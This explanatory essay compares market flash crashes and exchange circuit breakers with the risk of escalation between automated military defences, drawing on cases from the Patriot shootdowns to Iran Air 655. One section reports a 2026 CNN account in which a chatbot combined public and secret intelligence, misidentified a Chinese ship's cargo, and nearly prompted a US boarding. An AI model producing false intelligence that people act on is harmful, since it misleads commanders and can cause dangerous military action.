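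Most of Knight's mistaken trades therefore stood, and the firm had to close the unwanted positions at market prices. The next day, it first estimated the cost at about $440 million (Knight Capital, 2012). A group of other firms rescued the firm.

Nobody doubted that the orders were a mistake, but the rules for cancelling trades were based only on how far the price was from normal, and Knight had mostly paid prices that were bad but not absurd. Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". Cancelling the trades would have taken money from the traders who had gained from Knight's losses and had kept prices from moving further.

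Exchanges can reverse a mistake, but they do so rarely and somewhat reluctantly, and the party that made the mistake doesn't decide whether they will.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have less need to cancel absurd trades if they prevent them in the first place. Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges proposed that they all pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. They tried the rule first on companies in the S&P 500 index and later expanded the trial.

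A system called limit up-limit down replaced it from 2013. During the trading day, exchanges don't execute trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% on each side for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares and for many shares near the close. If offers stay at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes. The band now prevents a $40 share from selling for a cent in the middle of the afternoon.

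Regulators also changed the rule that halts trading in all shares at once, which was introduced after the 1987 crash. In 2010 it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, but the revised rule uses the S&P 500 and has lower thresholds. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for fifteen minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another fifteen, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. This rule and the price bands both began as trials. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide rule permanent in 2022.

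The revised rule would have stopped the market on 6 May 2010, when the S&P 500 was down as much as 8.58%. The halt would have begun in the few minutes before 2:47 p.m. and probably prevented many of the one-cent trades. It would also have kept prices near their low for 15 minutes, whereas the Dow actually regained most of the plunge in a minute and a half.

The market-wide halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. On 16 March the S&P 500 still finished the day 12% lower, because investors who had been given time to think still wanted to sell. A pause helps most when the price is wrong, and an exchange cannot tell during a crash whether it is.

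### The Treasury market turned around without a halt

On 15 October 2014 the market for American government bonds had a flash crash in reverse, with prices jumping and then falling back. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the annual return to a buyer, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and came back. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price rose and fell by about 1.4%, which is a lot for a bond that many investors treat as free of risk.

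In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), staff from five American agencies found no single cause for that day's swing in yields. The only notable news was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, released more than an hour before the swing. Yields had moved further within a day only three times since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement.

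The order books had thinned in the hour beforehand, as in 2010. The banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while they offered few or no bonds for sale in the main electronic market. The high-speed trading firms offered smaller quantities but kept the gap narrow, and as a group they kept quoting throughout. Trading never stopped. The futures exchange had circuit breakers, but the venues for the bonds themselves had none at the time.

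Buyers started more of the trades while prices were rising, and sellers started more of them while prices were falling. Investors' overall positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes, so a big change in their views of what bonds were worth is unlikely to explain the rise and fall.

This is good evidence that a market can recover without a halt, though it may be an easy case. The move was smaller than the E-mini's plunge, and a Treasury bond makes fixed payments, so it is easier to judge when its price is wrong.

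### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The new safeguards for shares had their first serious test on 24 August 2015. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, calls it the "first true opportunity" to judge the reforms. Worries about China had sent share prices down around the world. Before New York opened at 9:30 a.m., the fund that tracks the S&P 500 had already dropped more than 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen to its 5% limit, so nobody could trade it at a lower price, and traders had lost their usual guide to what shares were worth.

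The NYSE's own safeguards against a disorderly start kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The funds were trading, but the arbitrageurs who normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings often couldn't sell the underlying shares or see a current price for them.

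Fund prices dropped far below the value of their holdings, and the price bands caused 1,278 halts. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

Reopening after a halt could trigger another one. Before trading resumed, the exchange held an auction, but its rules limited how far the auction price could move. If too few people wanted to buy at the lowest permitted price, some sell orders went unfilled. When normal trading resumed, those orders could push the price straight into the next band, which started another five-minute halt. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported the SEC study's finding that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse.

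ICI, which represents the American fund industry, argued that the halts had worked but the rules for reopening had failed. The industry had an obvious interest in blaming the trading rules rather than its funds. But the NYSE's own remedies, set out in *Strengthening U.S. equity*, also dealt largely with reopening. They included wider limits on the auction price and automatic extensions of a halt when too many orders remained unfilled. The NYSE also stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

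The 2010 crash spread because arbitrageurs tied the markets so closely together. But in August 2015, safeguards caused some of the damage by halting trading in some securities and not others, which broke the link that normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings.

### Sterling and the exchange that stopped

Most currency trading happens directly between banks and on several competing electronic platforms, with no central exchange. On 7 October 2016 the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in well under a minute, shortly after midnight in London, when few sterling specialists were at work. The main official account is the Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), based partly on the Bank of England's analysis.

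The Chicago exchange, which trades sterling futures, halted them more than once. Meanwhile currency trading continued on other platforms, including Thomson Reuters Matching, which the middle column follows:

| London time | Pound on the Reuters platform | Sterling futures in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in heavy but orderly trading | Open |
| 00:07:15 | Reaches $1.24, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens sharply | Ten-second pause begins |
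| 00:07:29 | Still falling | Price reaches its daily limit of $1.2217, below which nobody may trade |
| 00:07:34 | Reaches $1.20, with no offers to buy left for a moment | At the limit |
| 00:07:41 | Trades as low as $1.1491 | At the limit |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | Back between $1.20 and $1.22 | At the limit |
| 00:09:29 | Volatile | Two-minute halt begins |
| 00:11:57 | Volatile | Second ten-second pause begins, after a brief reopening |

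The pound's reversal was very different from the market's in 2010. The pound hit its low sixteen seconds after the first pause ended and regained much of the loss while the futures price was stuck at its limit.

The halts may have made the fall worse. Some automated market makers used Chicago futures to check their own prices and to protect themselves against losses on the pounds they bought. When the futures stopped trading, these firms found it harder to set a price and may have withdrawn from the other platforms. The Bank for International Settlements says it can't separate this effect from that of the large price moves just before. But it concludes that halting trading on some venues and not others may have worsened both this crash and the one in August 2015.

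The pound may have stopped falling because forced sellers had nothing left to sell, which would have ended the feedback loop. Banks that sell currency options often protect themselves by selling pounds as the pound falls, much as portfolio insurance required investors to sell futures in 1987. The Bank of England's figures suggest that this hedging and customers' stop-loss orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion during the fall. Trading on the Reuters platform and in Chicago came to just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. According to the same figures, the pressure to sell levelled off at about the price where the pound stopped falling.

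Firms also had their own halts. Some market makers' programs stopped quoting for two to thirty minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart.

No common authority could cancel the trades afterwards. Some firms agreed with each other to cancel trades or change the price, and some contracts already allowed for this. Traders also needed to agree on the night's low, because certain contracts depended on it, but they told officials they were afraid that discussing it might break competition law. Buyers did return, and the pound finished the London day 1.7% lower than the day before.

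### When traders can see the halt coming

The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling. If trading will stop when prices are down 5%, and they are already down 4%, someone who planned to sell in the afternoon has a reason to sell now. If enough people do so, they will push prices down to the 5% threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price.

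The best-known example is the breaker China introduced on 4 January 2016, which was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5% stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it had moved 5% soon after the open, and it reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The market closed less than half an hour after it had opened, and the pause took up half of that time. The Chinese securities regulator suspended the breaker from the next day and said that a magnet effect had made things worse.

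The two thresholds were too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so sellers who waited risked being unable to sell. The American rule puts six points between the first and second thresholds and doesn't close the market for the day until the index is down 20%.

Evidence from American price bands is harder to interpret. Economists at the SEC found in a memo that the number and quality of offers fell as a share approached the edge of its band, and fell further when it got there. The consultancy Cornerstone then compared these cases with other large price moves and found a similar deterioration. The SEC economists suggest that traders might have withdrawn because they expected the halt, or might have withdrawn anyway because the price was moving fast. Nobody can tell which from prices alone, because a share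 about to hit its band is by definition moving fast.

### Nobody to halt the crypto market

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries, with no shared circuit breaker. Many customers borrow heavily to trade. If a trader puts up $10 to bet $100 that a coin will rise, a fall of 10% wipes out the stake, so the exchange's program sells to close the bet before the price falls that far. The sales lower the price and force other bets to close, the same kind of loop that stop-loss orders create.

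On Friday 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of trading positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 to below $105,000 and recovered part of the loss within hours. Some smaller coins lost more than half their value before rebounding.

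Buyers returned without a common halt, but they had less basis for judging the price than buyers of shares have. A bitcoin pays no profits or interest, so a trader who sees it fall by 14% has no independent way to tell whether it is too cheap.

The clearest mispricing was in USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers had used USDe as security for their bets, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange, so the fall forced more of those bets to be closed.

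Several exchanges also ran short of money to cover the losing bets and closed some of the winning ones. The winners kept their profit up to that point, but some had been holding the winning bet to offset a losing one elsewhere and were left with only the losing bet. Market makers had feared a similar outcome from cancelled trades in 2010.

No authority could cancel the day's trades. Binance instead chose to pay about $283 million to customers who had lost money because of the mispriced tokens.

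## Whether opposing armed forces are linked as closely as traders

How far a feedback loop between rival navies or air forces could grow depends partly on how well the two sides are connected. On the night of the sterling crash, traders on every platform could see a price for the pound and compare it with prices elsewhere, even though the currency market has no central exchange. Rival forces have no equivalent of these prices to watch.

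### What traders share

The E-mini links traders very closely because one exchange's computers handle nearly all the trading in it. They publish one price, which every program receives in the same format. They also put all the orders into a single sequence and record the time of each, so Aldrich and colleagues could later examine the afternoon of the crash millisecond by millisecond.

A program connected to the exchange can do only a handful of things, such as making an offer, withdrawing it or accepting another. An offer to sell ten contracts at 1056 means the same thing regardless of who made it or why. Traders can't see who is behind an offer, but the exchange can, and its records allowed Kirilenko and colleagues to follow more than 15,000 accounts.

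Exact price data, small trades and a shared price helped the crash spread. A program can react to a quarter-point move only if it can detect that move with certainty. It can react by selling as little as a single contract. Every sale reaches all the other programs at once, because it changes the price they are following.

Opposing forces have rough substitutes at best:

| On an exchange | Between opposing forces |
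|---|---|
| One price that everybody sees | Each side's own estimate, from its own sensors, of what the other is doing |
| One clock and one sequence of events | Separate clocks, and possibly a dispute about who fired first |
| A short list of permitted actions with fixed meanings | Almost any action, and many that could mean several things |
| An operator who knows who sent each order | Automatic identification that works among allies |
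| A full record in one place | Two partial records, both secret |

Each side also tries to spoil the other's estimate by jamming radars, sending out decoys and hiding what it can. If fighting starts, it may destroy the other's sensors, which cuts the connection between the two forces.

Traders also sometimes lack current information about the market, as when reports of SPY trades ran late on 6 May 2010. Everyone in the market wants such a fault repaired, but in war someone is usually disrupting the information on purpose.

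### How secrecy both weakens the link and adds to the danger

A frigate's radar picks up an enemy drone as a small moving object of uncertain type. The frigate's software will miss many of the drone's moves, and others will be too ambiguous to trigger a response. This supports Lindsay's view that war lacks the clean data on which automation depends, and it is a reason to expect fewer and shorter feedback loops than in a market. If the frigate and the drone each had an exact description of the other's software, including the distance at which it treats an approaching craft as a threat, each could adjust to tiny changes in the other's course. A disturbance could then pass back and forth between them much as it did between the E-mini and SPY.

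The same poor information makes each reaction cruder. Air-defence software must classify what the radar detects as, for example, an aircraft or a missile. Once it classifies something as an incoming missile, the battery either fires or doesn't, whereas a trader can sell a single contract. Secrecy therefore makes one side's machines less likely to react at all, but makes any reaction more likely to be a large mistake.

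It also rules out joint testing, even between two governments that are both terrified of an accidental war. To rehearse an encounter, each would have to show the other what its weapons treat as an attack, and the other would then know how to attack without setting them off.

Secrecy also makes an incident harder to interpret afterwards. A government whose drone has been shot down has its own records but not the other side's, so it can't tell whether the shot was ordered, caused by a fault or a reasonable response to something its own drone did. An honest claim of malfunction looks the same as a false one. This uncertainty can help keep the peace, as in Leys's example of the Russian air-defence system, but leaders who suspect the worst can just as easily reject a true claim.

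Traders also keep secrets and deceive each other, so in this respect they differ from armed forces only in degree. Firms guard their programs closely, and Sarao made millions by placing orders he meant to cancel. However, anyone could have accepted one of Sarao's fake orders before he withdrew it, and the exchange logged them all, so investigators could count them years later. A decoy that looks like a missile on a radar screen is not a missile, and no third party records what it was. Armed forces differ in kind from traders because enemies have no equivalent of the exchange to guarantee what a message means.

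### Two automated defences, with made-up numbers

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Two imaginary countries, A and B, have defences that return fire automatically. A's software launches *a* strikes for each strike it detects, and B's launches *b*. The numbers that follow are invented, and nobody outside the forces concerned knows what the real ones would be.

If A's defences fire 10 missiles by mistake, B's fire back 10 × *b*, and A's respond with 10 × *b* × *a*. Each full round multiplies A's salvo by *a* × *b*. This product is the loop gain, like the product of the two booksellers' multipliers in their price spiral. The exchange grows only if *a* × *b* is above 1.

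| | Growing: *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.8 | Fading: *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* × *b* | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| A fires by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| B answers | 8 | 5 |
| A answers | 12 | 7.5 |
| B answers | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| A answers | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| A's salvo after ten full rounds | 62 | 0.6 |

(Fractions of a missile are averages.) In the growing case, B always fires back less than it received. B's commanders could conclude from their own settings that their system calms things down, but the exchange would still grow. In the fading case, A fires back 1.5 times as many missiles as it receives, which looks reckless, but the exchange dies out after about 60 missiles in total. Neither side can tell from its own settings whether a fight would grow, because that also depends on the other side's rate of return fire, which is secret.

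The gain also depends on how accurately each side detects incoming strikes. If jamming hides a fifth of the strikes from each side, each side in the growing case answers only 80% of what the other fired. The gain falls to 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.77, and the exchange fades. If decoys and false echoes instead make each side count a fifth too many, the gain rises to 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, and A's salvo passes 150 after five rounds. Detection errors can therefore end an exchange or make it grow faster, depending on whether the software tends to miss strikes or report false ones. False reports can also start new exchanges.

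Real defences would have limits that the formula leaves out, such as a firing threshold, which can stop an exchange that starts with a small error but not one that starts with a larger error. Suppose neither side's software answers fewer than 9 strikes. In the growing case, A's mistaken 10 missiles draw a reply of 8, which A's software ignores, and the exchange ends. If A had mistakenly fired 12 missiles, B's reply would have been between 9 and 10, above the threshold, and the exchange would have kept growing.

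Ammunition also limits the loop. If each side has 100 missiles and there is no threshold, A has fired about 99 after its sixth salvo, and B about 79 after answering it. The loop then stops because A has almost none left. At ten seconds per reply, this takes less than two minutes, and by then the two countries have fired nearly 180 missiles at each other. The fall of the pound in 2016 may have ended similarly, because forced sellers had finished selling.

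Finally, a person might refuse to approve a reply. The exchange just described contains eleven replies. If an officer has to approve each one and agrees half the time, the chance that all eleven go ahead is about 1 in 2,000. If the officer agrees nine times out of ten, it is about 31%, and at 99 times out of 100 it is almost 90%. So a human check is unlikely to stop the exchange if the person nearly always follows the machine's advice. The calculation also overstates the chance of a refusal, because it treats each approval as a fresh decision. After the first false alarm, the missiles on the screen are real, and it is much harder to say no.

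### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

There is some evidence of how people and automated defences behave together under this kind of pressure. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in three cases of friendly fire. The forces concerned were allies with shared procedures and a common headquarters, so they were far better connected than enemies would be.

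Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's system identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the signal that allied aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both people on board.

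The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors. The Patriot's software used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could have recognised the aircraft by a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path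 changed.

A financial exchange would have supplied several things that were missing in the Tornado case, including a reliable way to identify participants and a picture that everybody shared. Two close allies had tried to set up both and failed on the night. Enemies would not try, so an unanswered identification signal would be normal and the crew could learn nothing from it. The case is also evidence against the idea that a looser connection is always safer, since the Patriot battery fired partly because it was badly connected to everyone else.

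On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Of these cases, this one comes closest to one system reacting to another. The day before, a Patriot crew had shot down an aircraft because it looked like a missile homing in on their radar. The F-16 pilot fired that kind of missile because a Patriot radar looked like a threat. Together, the two reactions could form a loop in which a radar lock provokes a missile and the missile provokes return fire.

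The episode ended after one shot. A pilot decided to fire on an allied battery, having mistaken it for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a group that advises the Pentagon. A spokesman for US Central Command said that everybody involved had "executed according to their training". If so, the episode resembles the case of the two booksellers more than that of Knight Capital, because the trouble came from how their actions combined.

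Allied aircrews could also call their own side for help when a friendly battery targeted them, an option enemies lack. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account by the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, in which aircrews under a Patriot's radar lock took evasive action and made frantic calls to airborne radar planes, asking them to get the Patriot to drop its lock. Such a call works only if the person who receives it can reach the battery and wants to help.

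In the third case, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that people would get a second look before anything fired. The system stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer in charge at battalion level then told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 there, killing its pilot.

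Horowitz and colleagues write that people made the final decision to fire in both shootdowns. That doesn't fit well with the account of John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. A person did give the order that led to the second shootdown, but Hawley says it was the wrong order and that nobody had decided to shoot. The overly tight link was within the American force, between an order and a launcher.

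Hawley traces part of the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft. As early as 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about using the automatic mode.

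When real attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of mistaken shots. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. That was only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but nearly one in five of Patriot's eleven engagements. In a crisis where neither side means to attack, there would be no hostile missiles, so every launch by an automated defence would be a mistake.

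The Patriot record is probably most useful to the argument about flash wars as evidence that a false signal can lead a real weapon to fire, even with trained people at the controls. It contains no evidence on the later steps. No Patriot battery fired at another, and no aircraft retaliated for the Tornado, so we can't use these cases to estimate *a* or *b*. They also don't show that opposing machines wouldn't escalate, because the victims had good reason to treat the shots as accidents.

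The three incidents also show how hard it is to find out what happened. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it credited the accuracy of its account to the US Army's help. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents, and its full report is classified. Two hostile governments in a crisis would have much less evidence to work with.

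The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of combat, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

A more recent case involved a chatbot and an intelligence report, but no automated weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed people familiar with the episode told CNN that the claim was false and that US forces had come close to boarding the ship because of it.

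Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

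All of this rests on CNN's four sources, and the other outlets mostly repeat them, so five articles about the incident amount to one piece of evidence. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it in public. Central Command didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told The Daily Beast that the military doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or government-made.

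Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and a strike in Minab, Iran. An AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data for that strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

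The headline-making claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the four sources and deserves some caution. War would have required the boarding to go ahead and China's leaders to then respond with force. The Maritime Executive makes the more modest and more plausible claim that the boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

If CNN's sources are right, a person passed on a false statement from a computer program, and commanders acted on it by sending up aircraft. This is close to the Suwalki Gap scenario that Brown and colleagues imagined, in which commanders approve what is really a machine's judgment. But here officials had time to check the report, and did, before the boarding party reached the ship, because cargo ships are slow. The swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, a few hundred metres apart, would leave no time for such a check.

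No Chinese machine was involved and the ship did nothing but sail, so the episode is not evidence that two countries' systems would amplify each other's reactions. It also gives little reassurance about what would have happened next, because nobody found out how China would have responded to armed Americans boarding one of its ships.

The chatbot's mistake suggests that the tightest links may run inside each country's own forces. Schuler writes that the familiar format of the report apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence. Trading on an exchange is fast partly because everyone accepts messages in a standard format without asking who wrote them or how. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes AI support for decisions from planning a campaign to attacking a target, which could let such a mistake spread further before anyone questions it. CNN's sources said that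 similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them.

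## Whether a mistaken attack can be halted or undone

Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because no American had yet set foot on it. Once a weapon has hit something, a government that wants to avoid war has to stop the firing before it escalates and then make up for the damage. Stock exchanges do the equivalent by halting trading and occasionally cancelling trades, but both measures depend on conditions that rival states mostly don't meet.

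### What a halt and a cancellation need

The Chicago exchange could halt trading for five seconds on 6 May 2010 because it had authority over both buyers and sellers. It had decided in advance what would trigger a pause, it could enforce one by not matching orders, and no trader gained an advantage over a rival who obeyed.

A halt can do harm when these conditions are not met. In October 2016 the same exchange halted its trading in the pound, but it had no authority over other platforms, where trading continued, and its halts may have deepened the pound's fall.

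To cancel a trade, an exchange needs a complete record of it, including who was on each side. Its members must have agreed beforehand that it may cancel trades, even if it sets the exact cutoff afterwards, as the exchanges did in 2010. The side that gained must also be able to return what the other side lost.

| Requirement | On an exchange | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: authority over both sides | The exchange | None that works in minutes; the UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but each of its five permanent members can veto one |
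| Halt: agreed trigger | A published price limit | None; each side decides for itself what counts as an attack |
| Halt: power to enforce | The computers stop matching orders | Each side controls only its own weapons |
| Halt: nobody gains by the pause | Roughly true, if all trading stops | Usually false |
| Cancellation: complete record | One log of every order | Two partial records, both secret |
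| Cancellation: identified parties | The exchange knows every account | Often clear for a missile or warship, less so for a cyberattack |
| Cancellation: prior consent | A condition of trading | Some treaties, and courts whose jurisdiction a state can contest |
| Cancellation: a loss that someone can return | Shares and money | Money and some equipment, but no lives |

### Lives, surprise and missiles in the air

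Death is the clearest example of a loss that can't be undone. Governments sometimes pay the families, but payment doesn't reverse the loss the way cancelling a trade returns an investor's shares.

A pause can cause a loss. Suppose A's stealth drones have flown unnoticed to within reach of B's radars when a halt takes effect on both sides. If B discovers the drones during the pause, it can move its radars and ready its defences, and A loses the advantage of surprise. By contrast, a trader with an order waiting in the E-mini when trading paused at 2:45:28 could still trade on it when the pause ended five seconds later. B and everyone else might be glad of A's loss, but A would foresee it and so have a reason not to agree to such halts.

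The pause can also hurt the victim of a mistake. If A and B each have 100 missile launchers and A accidentally destroys 40 of B's, a halt leaves B with 60 against A's 100. Cancelling the strike, if that were possible, would return both sides to 100. A could in principle scrap 40 of its own launchers to restore the balance, but it is hard to imagine a government doing that, especially within the hour.

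An order to stop firing does not stop every weapon already launched. Some can turn back or destroy themselves on command, but an ordinary shell can't, and neither can a submersible that is out of contact, like the one in Leys's scenario that sank a cruiser after the ceasefire.

### Testing the escalation metric

Brown and colleagues propose a treaty that would supply the missing trigger by putting a circuit breaker into every country's military AI. Their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law lists things the trigger might count, such as combatants and fronts, but leaves open who would count them.

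Suppose the breakers trip when the two sides together have 2,000 combatants in the area. A has 1,100 and B has 850, so the true total is 1,950 and nothing should happen. Each side knows its own numbers but has to estimate the other's. A overestimates B's force by 20%, arrives at a total of 2,120, and its weapons stop. B underestimates A's force by 20%, arrives at 1,730, and its weapons continue. A small and ordinary error in intelligence has stopped one side's weapons and left the other's free to fire, when neither side should have stopped. (All these numbers are invented.)

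B could also cause this on purpose by sending out decoys that A's sensors would count as real forces. Sarao did something similar when he filled the order book with sell orders he meant to cancel. A neutral body could do the counting instead, but it would need both sides' positions in real time, which is the information each side most wants to keep from the other.

Someone would also have to verify that the circuit breakers were in place. Altmann and Sauer, discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, note that an operator may be able to turn on autonomy by ticking a box on a screen, and that an autonomous weapon can look the same from outside as a remotely controlled one. They think no state would let others inspect its weapon software. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. The same objection applies to software circuit breakers. It also weakens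 the comparison that Brown and colleagues draw with the ban on chemical weapons, because inspectors can count chemical shells and take samples from tanks.

Altmann and Sauer suggest investigating incidents afterwards instead. A treaty would oblige states to install "glass boxes" in their weapons to keep secure records of the data passing between each weapon and its operators. After a suspicious incident, another member of the treaty could ask for the records, and an international monitoring organisation would receive them in encrypted form. This would help meet the requirement of a complete record and give a government that had suffered a malfunction some way to prove it. But the records would have to survive the fighting, and they would only become available long after it.

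A circuit breaker would face its hardest test when one side believes it is under attack. If B's breaker trips and missiles keep arriving, B can't tell whether A's breaker has failed, A has miscounted or A has cheated. B's commanders would want a way to override the breaker, and any government that feared an invasion would probably insist on one. With an override, the breaker would be closer to a recommendation to stop than an enforced halt. If A expects the fighting to stop at some level, it also has a reason to take what it wants before then. The Chinese securities regulator said its own circuit breaker had a similar effect in 2016, when investors hurried to sell before trading closed.

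Either side can limit an exchange of fire by lowering its loop gain, without a treaty, a referee or the other side's help. In the earlier example of two automated defences, the gain was 1.2. If B halves its response, the gain drops to 0.6. A's ten mistaken missiles then lead to about 35 missiles in total, counting both sides, before the exchange dies out. The drawback is that B also responds weakly to a real attack.

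### Iran Air flight 655

Governments have had to deal with real mistakes without any of these mechanisms. In the deadliest of the three cases here, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 while fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, describes the minutes before the ship fired.

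One of the boats had fired ten rounds ahead of the cruiser's helicopter, probably as a warning. The captain took the Vincennes into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and opened fire at 9:43 a.m. Four minutes later Iran Air flight 655 left for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used.

Velez-Green's account, which blames the Vincennes's automated radar, is only partly right. According to Cox, the radar correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. An operator had linked it to a military signal that probably came from a fighter still on the ground. The computer had also reassigned the airliner's tracking number to an American jet approaching a carrier to land. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew correctly told him that the aircraft with that number was descending. The Vincennes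 sent ten radio warnings, none of them on the air traffic control frequencies, and then fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

The captain of a nearby frigate had already concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed that the crew of the more advanced cruiser could see this even better than he could, so he didn't tell them.

The fighting then stopped without an order from any outside authority. Air traffic controllers in Dubai began asking about the missing aircraft, and the speedboat crews' superiors ordered them to break off and search for survivors. This may be the closest any of the three cases came to a halt, and one side imposed it on its own forces.

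By August the United States had apologised and told Iran that it would offer compensation to the families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran accused the United States of firing on purpose. It can't have helped that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said the Vincennes was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The official inquiry conceded mistakes by the Navy but also blamed Iran's actions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. The inquiry's papers, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), include an instruction to withdraw the one administrative censure that resulted. The captain later received a medal for his service.

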